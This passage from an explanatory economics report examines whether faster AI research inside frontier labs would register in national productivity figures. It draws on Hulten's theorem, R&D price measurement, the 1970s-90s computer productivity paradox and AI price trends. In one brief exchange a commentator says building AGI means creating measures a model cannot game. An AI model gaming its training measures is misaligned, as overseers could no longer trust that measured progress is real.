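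Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept that AI research will speed up before the economy does, but they reject the claim that the economy would follow within a year or two. In the 2025 exchange, Cotra replied that AI companies might use AI almost exclusively for further AI research. In that case, the rest of the world would see little change until the companies had a very general system that could learn new work from a few examples, and would then feel the effects suddenly. She added that AI may take a long time to reach the last cautious hospital or law firm, but that the first dangerous use could come much sooner because criminals would not wait for regulators' approval.

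Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) separates their argument about slow effects on jobs, which depends on slow adoption, from their argument about misuse, which depends on society's ability to build defences.

### What would count against each argument

Christiano's prediction would fail if world output doubled within one year without having first doubled over four, but that result would come too late to be of much use. Earlier evidence against it would be TED-AI arriving while world output was still growing at about 3 percent a year, which would suggest that the weaker systems before it had added little to growth. The prediction could still hold in that case, because output could double over four years before doubling within one. Flat productivity in 2026 does not contradict the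 prediction, which specifies the order of events but not their dates.

Erdil and Barnett's claim about AI's abilities would be wrong if a lab built a SAR while AI still could not do most other jobs. The claim would still hold if AI could do those jobs but employers had not yet given them to it. Even then, their forecast would fail if the SAR produced explosive technological progress before many people had lost work to AI.

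A SAR in 2027 would also contradict Narayanan's view that AI is far from matching human creativity, but not his view that the economy adapts slowly. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled contradicts neither view, because it concerns well-defined tasks, where he and Kapoor expect fast improvement. A surge in national output within a year or two of a breakthrough at a lab would contradict their claim that the economy adapts slowly.

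Narayanan also told Cotra what would change his mind sooner. He would count it against his speed limit if training on games and simulations carried over to messy real tasks. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Cotra then asked about records from inside AI companies that showed AI rising to the level of a team leader, making procurement decisions and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said these would substantially change his views.

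## What national productivity statistics can register: Hulten's theorem

The labs-first view fits the ordinary productivity growth of 2026 only if frontier labs are too small to noticeably affect the national figures. A theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 gives an estimate of how much an improvement at the labs would add to those figures. It implies that doubling the productivity of a company with Anthropic's revenue would give US total factor productivity (TFP) a one-time increase of about 0.1 percent.

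### The theorem and its assumptions

Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that, under certain conditions,

growth in aggregate TFP = the sum, over all industries, of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × (growth in that industry's TFP)

An industry's Domar weight is its sales divided by GDP, named after the economist Evsey Domar, who in 1961 proposed using these weights to add up industries.

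The weights can add up to more than one, because sales include what firms sell to each other, while GDP counts only final products. Suppose a mill sells $40 worth of flour to a bakery, and the bakery sells $100 worth of bread to households. If that is the whole economy, GDP is $100, the mill's weight is 0.4 and the bakery's is 1. If both become 1 percent more productive, aggregate TFP rises by 1.4 percent. The mill's improvement gives the bakery more flour, and the bakery's improvement gets more bread out of all its ingredients.

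Hulten assumed that markets are competitive, so that each product sells for what it costs to make one more unit. He also assumed that doubling all of an industry's inputs doubles its output, and he held the economy's total supply of labour and capital fixed.

*Hulten's Theorem* (Mukoyama, 2021) gives a short proof that shows why these assumptions matter. In a competitive economy, workers and materials are already where they produce the most value. If the mill becomes 1 percent more productive, the economy could move some workers from milling to baking, but a small change from the best arrangement adds or removes almost no value. The gain is therefore 1 percent more flour, worth 1 percent of the mill's sales. Dividing that by GDP gives the mill's Domar weight times 1 percent.

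### What a doubling at the labs would add

Suppose that the AI labs' sales equal 0.5 percent of GDP and their productivity doubles. The theorem applies to small changes, so the calculation splits the doubling into many small steps and adds them up. If the weight stays the same throughout, the steps add up to the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.693. Aggregate TFP then rises by

0.005 × 0.693 ≈ 0.0035, or about 0.35 percent.

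This raises the level of TFP once and leaves its later growth unchanged. If TFP would otherwise have grown by 1 percent a year and the doubling took one year, growth would be about 1.35 percent that year and 1 percent again the next. If AI doubles only the productivity of the labs' research, and that research is worth 0.1 percent of GDP, TFP rises by 0.001 × 0.693, or about 0.07 percent.

Anthropic's annualised revenue of $47 billion in May 2026 was about 0.15 percent of US GDP, which was a little over $30 trillion. Doubling the company's productivity would therefore add about 0.1 percent to GDP. Frontier labs would need combined sales of roughly $150 billion a year to reach the 0.5 percent share of GDP in the first example, and a combined research budget of roughly $30 billion a year to reach the 0.1 percent share in the second. If Anthropic spent as much on research as it earned in revenue,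 doubling the productivity of that research would also add about 0.1 percent to GDP.

METR's estimate implies that AI has roughly doubled the speed of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, so a gain of this size may already have happened. It would be very hard to find in the national figures, where the March 2026 revision and new data moved average growth over the business cycle by 0.2 percentage points a year.

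Much larger accelerations would also be hard to see. The AI 2027 scenario has a progress multiplier of 50 in September 2027. The natural logarithm of 50 is 3.9, so with research at 0.1 percent of GDP, this multiplier would add only about 0.4 percent to TFP. To add a full percentage point in one year, an industry with a weight of 0.5 percent would have to become more than seven times as productive. A small industry can still have a visible effect on TFP if it keeps improving quickly for many years, as computer manufacturing did.

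### How research enters GDP

These calculations assume that statisticians know how much research a lab produces. Statisticians can count the cars that leave a factory and look up their sale prices. But most research has no market price because it stays inside the company that did it. Discoveries also differ too much to count as units of the same product.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, treated a firm's research as a running cost until 2013. *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts* (Moylan and Okubo, 2020) describes how the bureau came to count it as investment, because its benefits can last for many years. By this measure, US research and development was worth $570 billion in 2017, or 2.9 percent of GDP. If every public and private research team in the country had become twice as productive, Hulten's formula would have given a gain of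 only 2 percent.

In its first experimental research accounts, in 1994, the bureau valued research by adding up what it cost, including the cost of failed projects, because few firms buy or sell research. Recorded research spending therefore rises when a lab hires more researchers or uses more chips, but not when it learns more from the same budget.

Statisticians then divide spending by a price index to separate changes in the amount of research from changes in its price. *Industry-level Output Price Indexes for R&D* (Robbins, Belay and colleagues, 2012), a staff paper for the bureau, compares several possible indexes. The table shows how the choice of index affects the results for an invented lab that spends $10 billion in each of two years and learns twice as much in the second. It uses the average yearly price changes that the staff paper gives for 1998 to 2007.

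| Price index | Yearly change in the index | Recorded change in the lab's research |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research inputs, such as wages and materials | +2.7 percent | −2.6 percent |
| Prices across the whole economy | +2.4 percent | −2.3 percent |
| Input costs, less economy-wide productivity growth | +1.2 percent | −1.2 percent |
| An ideal index of what the lab's money buys | −50 percent | +100 percent |

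Each of the first three indexes records a small fall in research in a year when it doubled.

An index of input costs has this effect because it assumes that researchers never become more productive. Recorded output then grows as fast as recorded inputs, so measured productivity growth in research is zero whatever the lab discovers. *Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021) gives the Covid-19 vaccines as an example. Researchers developed them extraordinarily quickly, and the vaccines helped the world economy reopen, but the investment data do not capture that speed.

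The bureau based its 1994 index on input costs. For later experimental accounts, it assumed that the price of research moves with the prices of the products of research-intensive industries. This made the index fall much faster because semiconductors and electronics were getting cheaper. Robbins and colleagues proposed the third index in the table. They subtracted economy-wide productivity growth because they had very little evidence on how fast research itself was improving. Under their index, a lab that doubles its research productivity receives the same adjustment as a lab that has not improved.

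Other methods give very different estimates. Robbins and colleagues cite Corrado, Goodridge and Haskel, who inferred the productivity of research from that of the industries that use it, and estimated that the price of research in the United Kingdom fell by 7.5 percent a year between 1981 and 2005. If that is right, the usual methods badly understate the amount of research that firms do. The price of drug research seems to have risen, since the number of new drugs per dollar of spending has declined.

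The official US price of research is still rising. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* shows the price of business research rising about 2.3 percent a year between 2020 and 2024. The bureau's *Gross Domestic Product* release shows that the price of all research was 4.1 percent higher at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. The index could have captured an improvement at the AI labs and still risen. If the labs do about 3 percent of US research, halving the price of their research would lower the national index by only about 2 percent, and rising wages elsewhere could offset that.

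Statisticians can also record a lab's progress when it sells the resulting model. If the lab charges the same price for a much better model, the accounts show more output only if the price index adjusts for quality. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, find that no official index captures how quickly AI of a given capability is becoming cheaper. In this preliminary paper, they separate the firms that produce AI from those that use it, and they expect AI to speed up its own production well before other firms have reorganised to use it.

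### Data centres and imported chips

Data centre construction enters GDP directly, as investment. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *NIPA Handbook*, the bureau estimates investment in most commercial buildings from a monthly survey of the value of construction work done. For equipment, it starts with what US manufacturers ship, subtracts exports and adds imports, then takes out what goes to consumers, to governments and into other firms' production.

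Imported chips count as US investment, but GDP measures only what a country produces, so statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, spending $3 billion on the building, $2 billion on American equipment and $5 billion on imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $5 billion, so GDP rises by $5 billion. Headlines about AI investment can therefore greatly overstate how much AI adds to output.

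The $5 billion also does not measure how useful the data centre will be. The figure would be the same whether the owner trained a superhuman researcher there or left the chips switched off.

Many firms rent computing power for AI from a cloud company instead of buying chips. Bontadini and colleagues note that the national accounts can treat these payments as a running cost, even where the firm is in effect using capital. The software industry then looks more profitable, and the firms that rent from it seem to use less AI capital than they do. Statistics on investment by industry will therefore miss some of AI's spread.

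### When a small industry matters more than its sales

Hulten's formula is accurate for small changes in productivity, but a large change can alter the weights it uses. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends the theorem to cover such changes. In an essay for EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021), Baqaee illustrates the idea by comparing the US electricity industry with Walmart. Both have sales of about 3 percent of GDP, so under the theorem a 1 percent change in the productivity of either has the same aggregate effect. But a large fall in productivity would do far more damage in electricity, because nearly every firm needs power, while Walmart's customers could shop elsewhere.

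When an essential input such as electricity becomes scarce, its price rises so steeply that people spend a larger share of their income on it. Its Domar weight grows, and each further loss does more harm than the last. Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for such effects almost tripled the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s. Conversely, as electricity becomes cheaper, its share of spending shrinks, and each further improvement adds less to output.

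AI could follow either pattern. If customers respond to better and cheaper AI by spending much more on it, the labs' weight will rise and the simple formula will understate the gain. Suppose the labs become ten times as productive while their sales grow steadily from 0.5 to 5 percent of GDP. The average weight of 2.75 percent gives a TFP gain of about 6 percent, whereas the original weight gives 1.2 percent. But if firms cannot make use of better AI because other steps in their work slow them down, spending on AI could shrink as its price falls, and the simple formula would overstate the gain.

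Rising productivity in a small industry has an outsized effect mainly if the industry also grows. The labs' revenue would therefore give observers some indication of their importance, since the two would grow together. For the same reason, Baqaee and Farhi's result gives little reason to expect a big jump in GDP from research that a lab keeps to itself.

AI labs also fit Hulten's assumptions poorly. Training a model is expensive but running another copy costs little, so a lab can double its output without doubling its inputs. To recover the cost of training, it has to charge more than the cost of running the model. In such a market, sales no longer reliably measure an industry's effect, and moving workers and capital between firms can by itself raise or lower TFP. Baqaee reports in EconomicDynamics that such movements accounted for about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2014. Rival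 labs and users may also benefit from a discovery without paying for it. The 0.1 percent figure is therefore rough, but the errors would have to be very large for the true effect to be a visible boom.

### Gains that come later

Hulten's theorem applies to a single moment, with a fixed amount of capital, so it leaves out the investment that higher productivity encourages. Hulten had earlier estimated that productivity growth explained 34 percent of US output growth between 1948 and 1966 by the usual method, and nearly 64 percent once he included the extra capital that it had made possible.

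The more important omission for AI research is the effect on other firms that use the improved models. Suppose better AI makes firms 5 percent more productive in industries whose sales add up to half of GDP. The same formula gives a gain of about 2.5 percent, roughly 25 times the gain from doubling Anthropic's productivity. Statisticians would record this gain as productivity growth in those industries when the firms adopted the AI, and could see it even if they had missed the research behind it.

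The theorem cannot predict such gains, because Hulten took each industry's productivity growth as given and only worked out how it adds up across the economy. This limit matters if AI speeds up research year after year. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare the light bulb with the microscope. The light bulb made work safer and more productive as it spread, but once every workplace had one, growth returned to its earlier rate. The microscope made research more efficient and so raised growth for much longer. They find that generative AI has features of both, and caution that firms have usually taken a long time to adopt revolutionary technologies.

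Steam power took about a century to noticeably affect the national figures. According to Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, steam engines improved extremely fast from the start, but their production did not reach 4 percent of GDP until the 1860s. They think AI will affect the figures sooner, because software production is already about 4 percent of GDP in some economies and the wider production of business knowledge is 10 to 15 percent.

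Bontadini and colleagues also argue that AI is already visible in US data. Labour productivity growth rose from 0.8 percent a year between 2012 and 2017 to 2.0 percent between 2017 and 2024, and they estimate that the production and use of software accounted for half of the increase. This is good evidence that a sector making up about 6 percent of the business economy can move the national figures, but weaker evidence about AI, since most software in those years had little to do with language models and the first widely used chatbot appeared only in late 2022. Frontier labs are also a small part of the software industry, so the finding is compatible with a large acceleration inside them that the statistics would not show.

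### Acemoglu's forecast

The best-known use of Hulten's theorem in the debate about AI produced a very low forecast of productivity gains. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) applied a version of it to tasks instead of industries. He argued that as long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, its effect on TFP depends on how many tasks it affects and how much it saves on each.

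Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, sets out the calculation as a product of four numbers:

TFP gain ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth giving to AI × labour's share of income × average saving in time

AI could do tasks that account for about 18 or 19 percent of wages, and it would be cost-effective in about a quarter of them. Labour's share of income is about 65 percent. Acemoglu based the saving on experiments from 2022 and 2023, in which writers finished tasks about 40 percent faster with AI and call-centre workers resolved 14 percent more issues an hour. The average of the two is about 27 percent. Multiplying the rounded figures for the share of wages, the cost-effective fraction, labour's share and the average saving gives about 0.8 percent. Adhikari reports an estimate of 0.62 percent over ten years, or about 0.06 points a year.

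Anthropic's economists used the same theorem and a similar share of wages but forecast 1.8 points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for failures and bottlenecks. Adhikari traces most of the gap to the savings on each task. Anthropic's data from late 2025 suggest people work 9 to 12 times as fast with its Claude models. That figure is probably too high, because Claude estimated the times and people tend to give it tasks they expect it to do well. Acemoglu's figure is probably too low for 2026, because the AI in his experiments was far weaker than today's.

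The size of the gap shows how much the forecast depends on what the models can do, which is exactly what faster research would change. Suppose that better models doubled the share of tasks AI can do to 37 percent, made AI worth using for three quarters of them and raised the average saving to 50 percent. With labour's share unchanged, the same formula gives

0.37 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.50 ≈ 0.09, or about 9 percent,

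which is eleven times the result with the original rounded inputs. These new inputs are invented, and employers might take many years to use AI so widely. Acemoglu's method can value any set of inputs, but it does not forecast how quickly they will change. His low estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to what the AI of 2022 and 2023 would add as firms adopted it, and it leaves open whether the labs will use AI to build much better models.

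## The computer industry's productivity growth during the slowdown of 1973 to 1995

US productivity grew slowly from 1973 to 1995, even though computers improved very quickly. *Raising the Speed Limit* (Jorgenson and Stiroh, 2000) estimates that total factor productivity rose by only 0.34 percent a year. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that "we can see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Gordon, 2000, *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions*). Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox. It is the closest precedent for the claim that AI labs could be speeding up while the wider economy looks ordinary.

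### A fast industry in a slow economy

In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) separated computer and semiconductor makers from the rest of US nonfarm business. The table gives growth rates in percent a year and contributions in percentage points.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth, computer makers | 11.6 | 11.6 | 16.3 |
| TFP growth, semiconductor makers | 30.9 | 22.7 | 45.0 |
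| TFP growth, all other industries | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Contribution of computers and semiconductors to total TFP growth | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Total TFP growth | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.25 |

At these rates, computer makers doubled their productivity about every six years between 1974 and 1995, and chip makers doubled theirs about every three. Between 1974 and 1990 the two industries' Domar weights totaled only about 1.3 percent, yet the industries supplied half of all TFP growth. Computers did show up in the productivity statistics, but only in the figures for the industries that made them. TFP in the rest of the economy was growing by about 0.2 percent a year, and the two industries were so small that they raised the total only to 0.4 percent.

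Computers also added little to growth in the firms that bought them. Oliner and Sichel concluded in 1994 that expectations of a larger effect had been unrealistic, because computers were still a small part of the country's capital. In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year, but it earned only 1.4 percent of business income. Growth accounting multiplies these two figures, which gives a contribution of about a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth.

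### How statisticians measured the gain

Counting computers is a poor way to measure the industry's output, because this year's machine is better than last year's. If the industry sells the same number of computers at $2,000 each in both years, but this year's model is twice as good, a simple count shows no change in output. Statisticians who adjust for quality would record that the price halved and output doubled.

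This adjustment requires an estimate of how much an improvement is worth. The US national accounts use a hedonic regression, which compares the prices of many computer models and estimates how much buyers pay for extra speed, memory, disk capacity and other features. If computers with the same features sell for less over time, the quality-adjusted price has fallen. Gordon reports that, by this measure, computer prices fell by 14.7 percent a year between 1987 and 1995 and by 31.2 percent a year between 1996 and 1999.

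Estimates of the computer industry's progress depend heavily on what is measured. The official index implied that a dollar bought 5.2 times as much computer at the end of 1999 as it had six years earlier. Over the same period, Gordon notes, performance per dollar rose 16-fold for processors, 76-fold for memory and 176-fold for hard disks.

Oliner and Sichel then worked out productivity from prices:

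growth in an industry's TFP = TFP growth in other industries + the rate at which its price falls relative to theirs + any extra growth in its input costs

If chip prices fall steeply while the prices of chip makers' inputs do not, the makers must be getting more out of those inputs, or they would soon be selling at a loss. Computer makers' input costs did fall, because chips became cheaper, so part of the fall in computer prices is attributed to progress in chip making.

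Prices can also fall because demand is weak, as it was in Asia and Latin America in 1997 and 1998. Oliner and Sichel therefore looked at the profits of Intel, the largest chip maker. Its average profit margin rose from 20 percent in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99, which suggests that its costs were falling even faster than its prices. They considered this check far from definitive.

### Making computers or using them

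After 1995, growth in output per hour rose from about 1.6 percent a year to 2.7 percent, and stayed high into the mid-2000s. Economists agreed that computer makers had contributed to the revival but disagreed about how much the businesses that bought the computers had contributed.

Oliner and Sichel attributed 0.46 percentage points of the initial pickup to firms' growing use of computers, software and communications equipment. Faster progress in making computers and the chips inside them contributed another 0.26 points. Together these account for about two thirds of the pickup.

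Jorgenson and Stiroh also found a large contribution from investment in computers, but they traced most of the TFP gains to the industries that produced information technology. Those industries generated less than 5 percent of gross domestic income, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). Finance and other services had invested heavily in computers but still had slow productivity growth, although this may partly reflect the difficulty of measuring their output.

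Gordon was more sceptical that computers had raised productivity in the industries that used them. Firms tend to hire with a delay, so output per hour rises temporarily during a boom, and he attributed 0.54 percentage points of growth in 1995–99 to this effect. After removing it, he found that growth in output per hour had risen by only 0.05 points in the 88 percent of the economy outside durable manufacturing, much less than the extra computers should have added. He concluded that Solow's paradox still held for most of the economy.

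Part of the disagreement comes from how economists estimate the value of using a computer. Oliner and Sichel assumed that firms earned the same net return on every kind of capital, rather than observing how much computers added to their owners' output. A personal computer loses value so quickly that, in 1997, it had to earn 68 percent of its value in a year: 4 percent as a net return, 30 percent to cover depreciation and 34 percent to cover falling prices. If many firms bought computers that earned less, this method overstates the benefit.

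Other assumptions gave very different results. Michael Kiley, who assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's work, estimated that hardware had reduced output growth by 0.27 points a year between 1985 and 1998. Karl Whelan estimated that hardware had added 0.82 points a year between 1996 and 1998. Oliner and Sichel thought Kiley overstated the cost of the transition, because his model implied that spending on support and training would drop sharply once the investment boom ended.

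Later data did not settle the matter. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, confirmed that information technology drove the pickup in productivity growth between 1995 and 2000. After 2000, the contributions from producing and using it both fell, yet productivity grew even faster for several years. Industries whose profits had dropped most tended to have the largest productivity gains, which suggests that cost cutting played a part. Firms may also have been learning to make better use of the computers they had bought in the 1990s. The evidence that computer makers raised national productivity is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their customers did.

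### How AI labs compare with computer makers

Frontier labs are a smaller part of the economy than computer and chip makers were. A company with Anthropic's 0.15 percent of GDP would have to become almost four times as productive every year to add 0.2 points a year to TFP growth, the amount the computer and chip industries added between 1974 and 1990. Even with a contribution that large, Solow could not see the computer age in the productivity statistics. The British steam industry is a closer match in size. Bontadini and colleagues put its weight at 0.2 percent between 1760 and 1800, when making and using steam engines added only about 0.01 points a year to labour productivity growth.

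Progress at AI labs is also harder to measure than progress in the computer industry was. Economists could look at the prices of the machines that computer makers sold and find the improvement that the national total obscured. A lab does not sell its experiments, so faster research might not show up in even a detailed breakdown by industry until the lab sold a better model.

The history of computing gives some reason to doubt that fast progress will keep accelerating. Bontadini and colleagues class both computers and AI as technologies that can speed up innovation as well as ordinary production. Yet TFP growth among computer makers was no faster in 1991–95 than in 1974–90, and among chip makers it slowed. TFP growth in both industries jumped in the late 1990s, but this did not lead to runaway growth.

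Gordon argues that computing had limited effects because people have a fixed amount of time and limited brainpower, so each addition to computing power is worth less than the one before. Spending on computers stayed at about 1.3 percent of the private business economy even as computer prices collapsed. He was writing about computer users, but a similar limit applies to research if people still have to choose the designs and interpret the results. AI that could do that work would relax the limit. The precedent is therefore a reason to doubt that faster tools alone would produce runaway growth, but it is weaker evidence about AI that replaces researchers.

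### Software since 2012

A small industry has again supplied much of the recent growth in US productivity. Bontadini and colleagues find that TFP growth rose from 0.4 percent a year between 2012 and 2017 to 0.9 percent between 2017 and 2024. Software-producing industries make up about 6 percent of the nonfarm business economy but supplied more than 40 percent of that acceleration. Their TFP grew by 5.6 percent a year in the later period, about half the rate of computer makers before 1995. But the software industries are several times larger than the computer makers were, so they added more than a third of a percentage point a year to national TFP growth.

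These industries also use their own products heavily. About a third of the productivity gain from the growing use of software came from its use by software producers. Software accounted for 45 percent of US business spending on research and development in 2022, and the same industries did nearly 60 percent of that software research.

Bontadini and colleagues say only further research could show definitively whether AI caused the acceleration. Their software category includes newspaper publishing and data storage but excludes most software that other firms write for themselves.

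Between 2015 and 2019, productivity growth in software production added 0.17 points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States but only 0.04 points in ten EU countries, although the industry's share of the economy was similar in both. The calculation uses each country's own price indexes for software output, so part of the gap may come from differences in how statisticians adjust prices for quality.

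### AI prices as an early sign

Bontadini and colleagues (2026) propose watching the price of AI services for an early sign of wider economic effects. Their reasoning resembles Oliner and Sichel's. If AI producers improve faster than other firms, AI should become cheaper relative to other products. Customers then have a reason to use more of it, but they need time to reorganise their work, so the price should fall before most of the productivity gains appear.

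To test the idea, Bontadini and colleagues collected the launch prices of 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word. For each model, they averaged the prices of input and output tokens and divided the result by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's public counterpart to Anthropic's capabilities index. They left out two models with unusual prices and gave less weight to six expensive launches.

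The unadjusted price fell by 24.5 percent a year, and the price adjusted for capability fell by 38.5 percent, faster than computer prices fell even in the late 1990s. But with only 19 releases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13.7 to 56.2 percent a year, and the lower end is slightly below the rate for computers before 1995. The data also appear to contain a dating error, since they list GPT-5 under January 2026, although OpenAI released it in August 2025. Such errors could noticeably change an estimate based on so small a sample.

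The adjustment for capability is less reliable than the one for computers, partly because it depends on how the capability scale is numbered. Epoch AI set its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If both models charged the same price per token, dividing by these scores would make GPT-5 about 13 percent cheaper. If Epoch AI had labelled the same two levels of ability 30 and 50, GPT-5 would be 40 percent cheaper. A hedonic regression avoids this problem by using what buyers pay for better features. Tokens are also an imperfect unit of work, because one model may need many more of them than another to finish the same task.

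Falling prices would not show that AI was speeding up research at the labs, because prices also fall when chips become cheaper or when companies accept lower profits to win customers. Bontadini and colleagues left out R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because they attributed its very low price to a strategy for entering the market. A chip shortage like the one in 2026 could also keep prices high while algorithms improved quickly.

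The experience with computers suggests that falling prices can also be a very early sign. Quality-adjusted computer prices were already falling by about 15 percent a year in the late 1980s, well before national productivity growth picked up. That rate doubled when the pickup came, so a change in how fast AI prices are falling may be more informative than the fall itself. Bontadini and colleagues see signs of such a change around April 2024, but their estimates are averages for the whole period.

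Cheaper AI may also add less to output than its falling price suggests. Using data from 12 countries for 1998–2007 and 2011–19, Bontadini and colleagues estimate that when information technology becomes cheaper, firms buy more of it, but not enough to keep its share of their costs from falling. In the United States, the share of income earned by digital capital has risen sharply since 2017, but only modestly outside the software industry. These estimates largely predate modern AI, which might be easier to substitute for workers than earlier software was.

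The main drawback of a price index for the labs-first view is that it covers only models that companies sell. If a lab used a much better model to speed up its own research without releasing it, the index would not change.

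## Whether weak results in ordinary work predict weak results in AI research

National statistics could miss a speed-up inside AI labs, but flat productivity might still be evidence against it. If AI adds little in most offices because it makes careless mistakes, learns little on the job and misses context that employees take for granted, the same faults should hold back AI research, which is also office work. The inference fails if AI disappoints mainly because firms are slow to adopt it, or because its developers have put little effort into jobs other than AI research.

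### Patel's argument about learning on the job

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel began arguing that AI models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them much less productive than their intelligence suggests. An employee who learns in the first week that a client hates long emails will remember it for years, whereas a model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training. The model can follow notes it is given, but it doesn't build skill over months of correction.

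Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how the researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 in February to write an article for the group's newsletter, then gave it about forty comments in two rounds. The model fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch.

Developers cannot solve this by training the model a little more after each day's work. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese-language report on a discussion that Patel hosted, cites Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten. He said that after hundreds of small updates a model begins to lose general abilities it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning does less damage, but it also adds little new knowledge. A lab's researchers need this kind of learning too, such as remembering why last month's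 experiments failed, so the same weakness should affect AI research.

Patel still thinks models have this fault, but he no longer expects it to delay automated research for long. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicts superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

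Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. AI went from a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026, though it showed little sign of being able to ask profound new questions. He thinks the same kind of skill is worth even more in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want new concepts, whereas labs want any change to the training recipe that measurably improves the model, even if no one can explain why it works. AI could find many such changes through persistence and by combining ideas from neighbouring fields.

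*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. Patel complains that GPT-6 can't be his video editor, but he expects a narrow advantage in AI research to be enough, because that research produces more general models. If this advantage led to as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, the resulting models might have the learning abilities that today's models lack.

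One of his readers, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replied that labs already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had funded of pre-training, the initial training of models on large bodies of text. In that study, better data explained more of the progress between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did, and the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text. That work requires skill in machine learning but no expertise in other fields.

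His reply is convincing for pre-training, where a lab has a reliable number to improve, but weaker for later training, which shapes how a model behaves. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who took part in the discussion 张 describes, said labs need many people for this stage because only people can judge how the model should act in countless situations.

### Faults of the model and frictions of adoption

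Some causes of weak results would follow AI into a lab, and others would mostly stay outside.

| Cause of weak results | In an ordinary firm | In a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable work | Mistakes reach customers, or staff spend time checking for them | Mistakes waste chips and time, but software catches many of them |
| Little learning on the job | Staff repeat the same corrections | Researchers do too, though the lab can train its next model on the corrections |
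| Weak judgement | AI makes poor choices when goals are vague | AI chooses poor experiments or misreads the results |
| Missing context | Knowledge sits in people's heads and in systems that AI can't open | Code and experiment records are on the lab's own computers, but some knowledge is still unwritten |
| Regulation and rules on data | Approval can take months or years | Few rules apply to internal experiments |
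| Reorganisation | The firm has to redesign jobs and retrain staff | The lab has to do this too, but with fewer people, who know the technology well |

Adoption figures cannot show whether firms use AI less because it makes too many mistakes or because they haven't yet reorganised around it. *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) reports that research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found a gap between the AI industry's claims and actual use in workplaces. Either cause could explain that gap.

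Tests that give AI real work directly come closer to isolating the model's faults. In February, Ho tried AI on three of Epoch AI's own tasks, and it failed all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report a larger test from October on jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded AI by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. Regulation and purchasing rules did not limit the use of AI in this test, so the 35 percent shortfall reflects the models or the way the testers used them.

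Even a weakness in the model itself may matter less in an AI lab. One of Ho's tasks was to copy an article from Google Docs to the newsletter's website, which takes a person about two hours. One AI agent struggled to copy and paste, and another made up the footnotes. In his write-up for Epoch AI, Ho cited a finding that the tasks AI could complete through a visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than those it could complete in METR's main tests. Much office work is done through such interfaces, but an AI agent in a lab can do most of its work in code.

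Weak judgement is the fault most likely to carry over to AI research, because a lab can't avoid it by giving the model better software or more data.

### Why other work might lag

Ordinary work could also lag because labs care less about it. According to *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a 2025 post, every serious lab is trying above all to automate AI research, and other jobs matter mainly as a way to raise money. If so, slow progress in AI research suggests the work is hard to automate, because labs are already trying as hard as they can, while slow progress in teaching or fiction writing may only mean that no lab has made it a priority. The post predicts that labs will turn to such jobs after automating their own research, so teachers and writers will see more sudden change than researchers did.

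Test scores fit this account. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. Labs had targeted both fields, and software can check answers in both. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

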